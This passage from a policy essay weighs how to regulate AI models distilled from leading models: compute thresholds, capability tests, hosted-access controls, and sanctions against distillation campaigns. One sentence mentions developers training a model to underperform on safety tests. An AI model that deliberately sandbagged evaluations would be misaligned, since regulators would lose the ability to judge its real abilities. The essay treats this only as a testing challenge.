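|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6 × 10²⁴ × 2.5 = 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times | 6 × 10²⁴ × 10 = 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 times | 6 × 10²⁴ × 50 = 3 × 10²⁶ |

The right-hand column shows what researchers call adjusted compute, the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. This measure is fairer than adding the teacher's full training compute to the student's, because a student that learned little has low adjusted compute. But to calculate it, a regulator first has to measure the student's performance, and could then base the decision on that measurement.

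A fixed factor avoids the measurement, but it would cover small university projects, as would counting the teacher's compute in full. The Qwen base of the s1 model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the EU's ordinary threshold of 10²⁵ but above the reduced one of 10²⁴. Training it on 1,000 traces from Gemini would therefore change its legal class.

A minimum amount of added compute wouldn't solve this. For ordinary fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting only work that exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive this from a scaling law in which a 2% improvement in a model's loss, about the smallest that researchers can reliably detect, requires 14.4% more compute:

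0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

DeepSeek's distillation added only about 0.05% to the compute used to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, but made the model far better at competition maths. A minimum based on a general scaling law would therefore exclude the cases that prompted the concern about distillation.

The teacher's compute is also a poor measure of what the student learned. In the formula Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their experiments, the student's performance depends on how good the teacher is, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. They also found that when a teacher already exists, the best choice is one trained for longer than is efficient for its size, since a smaller teacher takes less compute to run. Suppose two teachers are equally good, but one took 10²⁵ operations to train and the other 3 × 10²⁵. Their students should be equally good, but if the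 teacher's compute counted toward the student's total, one student would have three times as many operations added as the other.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used in a model's own pre-training, because scaling laws describe that stage and developers modify finished models too often to recalculate the total each time. They accept that later improvements can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and they would account for these improvements by testing the finished model.

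Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, propose regular reviews of the EU's threshold. Reviews can adjust the threshold for general gains in efficiency, but a threshold low enough to cover most student models would also cover many weaker models trained without a teacher.

### Testing what the student can do

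A rule based on measured capabilities would treat a stolen copy, a distilled model and a model trained from scratch alike if they could do the same things. The regulator wouldn't have to identify the teacher model, and the rule would cover a developer who had downloaded the teacher model's answers from a public collection.

Heim and Koessler want to use compute to select which models to examine, then capability tests to decide what safety measures the developers must take. Gupta and Reddie would make capability central from the start. They define AI weaponisation to include a system's "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, even if its developer intended none, and propose regularly updated tests of the relevant abilities. A model distilled from one that can hack would meet that definition only if it could hack too.

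California came close to a rule of this kind. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, as judged by common benchmarks. An efficient student model might have met that description with much less compute. Legislators replaced the wording with fixed thresholds for operations and cost, which gave developers more certainty.

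Certainty is a serious advantage because a model's test results depend on how it is tested. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored lower than R1 on AIME when each gave one answer per problem, but the distilled model's most common answer out of 64 was right more often than R1's single answers. So a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by using more compute on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer questions can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. A safety test should therefore give the distilled model as many attempts and tools as a determined user could use. Testers also have to watch for developers who train a model to do badly on the test, which is one reason Heim and Koessler prefer compute as the first filter.

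That filter is least reliable for distilled models, so a regulator needs another way to decide which of them to test. Heim and Koessler suggest considering the number of users as well as compute. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a model gains users only after its release. If its developer publishes the weights, the test will come too late because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, nobody can reverse such a release.

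A legislature could instead make substantial training on a leading model's answers a reason to test. The developer would have to test the student for a few dangerous abilities before releasing it, and would have no further duties if the student scored poorly. This rule assumes only that training on the teacher's answers makes unexpected dangerous abilities more likely, not that the student equals its teacher. The s1 researchers would have had to run some tests, but they wouldn't have been treated as providers of a dangerous model. However, the rule depends on the developer admitting that it used the teacher, which an ordinary capability test does not. A company that had collected the answers through false accounts would probably deny it, and the regulator would have to rely on the company's compute, its published test scores or evidence from the teacher's provider.

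### Controlling hosted access

The fourth answer regulates how providers give access and how customers obtain it, and places no rules on the student model. The idea of controlling a model through access is older than the recent campaigns. Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that a trained model is both a tool and a piece of information. A provider can let customers use the tool while keeping the information needed to recreate it, somewhat as a laboratory can make DNA to order after screening the request.

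Shevlane distinguishes use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop customers from altering the model or building their own version without those limits. Use controls depend on the second set, because a customer who can build an unrestricted version can evade a ban on harmful uses. He lists training on a model's outputs among the threats and suggests limiting the number of queries, though a campaign spread over thousands of accounts can stay within such limits.

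The obvious objection is that this concentrates power in a few companies, which can favour their own interests when deciding who gets access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, and that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives them no say in how others use it. His reply is strongest where public rules actually constrain the provider. If a provider can forbid all training on its answers and also decide which researchers are exempt, the objection is still strong.

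Existing export law may already require providers to restrict some individual answers. Just Security reports that leading American models have produced information that probably falls under US arms-export rules. The article argues that the provider is then the exporter and may be liable even if a user tricked the model. But classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result may depend on the user's nationality, which the provider often can't verify. The article therefore recommends strict controls only for the most sensitive subjects. Such controls could stop a distiller from collecting weapons data but would hardly affect the answers about coding and tool use that Moonshot and MiniMax sought.

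To protect general abilities, the government has to act against the people who collect the answers. IAPS argues that blocking accounts won't deter them because each attempt costs so little, and that companies selling access through proxies profit from the volume. It recommends considering export restrictions and sanctions, along with common defensive standards for smaller providers. IAPS acknowledges disagreement about how much distillation helps and justifies action partly as a precaution.

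Just Security's article on the Chinese campaigns sets out an order of escalation:

1. The Commerce Department adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List.
2. The president creates a new sanctions programme that can stop American cloud companies from supplying them with training compute, and can freeze the assets of the individuals and proxy services involved.
3. If the campaigns continue, the government freezes the assets of the companies themselves.

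At each step, the government would state what the companies had to do to have the measures lifted. The article favours this over immediate sanctions, which could provoke China to restrict exports of critical minerals and would leave Washington with few further threats to make. It also responds to the charge that American developers are hypocrites because they trained on other people's writing without permission. It argues that courts can deal with those disputes, while the Chinese campaigns involved fraud and could benefit China's military. This argument applies to campaigns that used false accounts, but not to an honest customer who breaks the provider's terms.

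The Entity List doesn't appear to have been effective against distillation so far. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named it among the companies distilling American models. Their advisory covers a period that began shortly before the listing, so some of the distillation may have happened before Zhipu was listed. The list also restricts exports to a company but doesn't by itself close accounts opened under other names.

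The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) raises the related problem of companies using foreign subsidiaries to escape national controls, as spyware companies have long done. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which current export law apparently allowed. The Atlantic Council wants resellers and business customers to disclose their ultimate owners, and wants officials to track individuals who reappear at new companies. These checks would help providers connect accounts that look unrelated, but would also burden many honest customers.

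Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor or control AI systems in use and found that working commercial technology already existed for fifteen, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Rules on hosted access also do little about a student model that already exists. Its maker can use it without asking the provider, and can publish the weights for people who never had an account with the provider.

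Restrictions on distillation can still delay the next student model. Pilz and colleagues emphasise the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to people who would misuse it, because defenders can use this time to prepare. For example, if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its provider can give security teams access first so they can fix the most serious ones. As training gets cheaper, others will eventually be able to build models with the same ability even if nobody distils the original.
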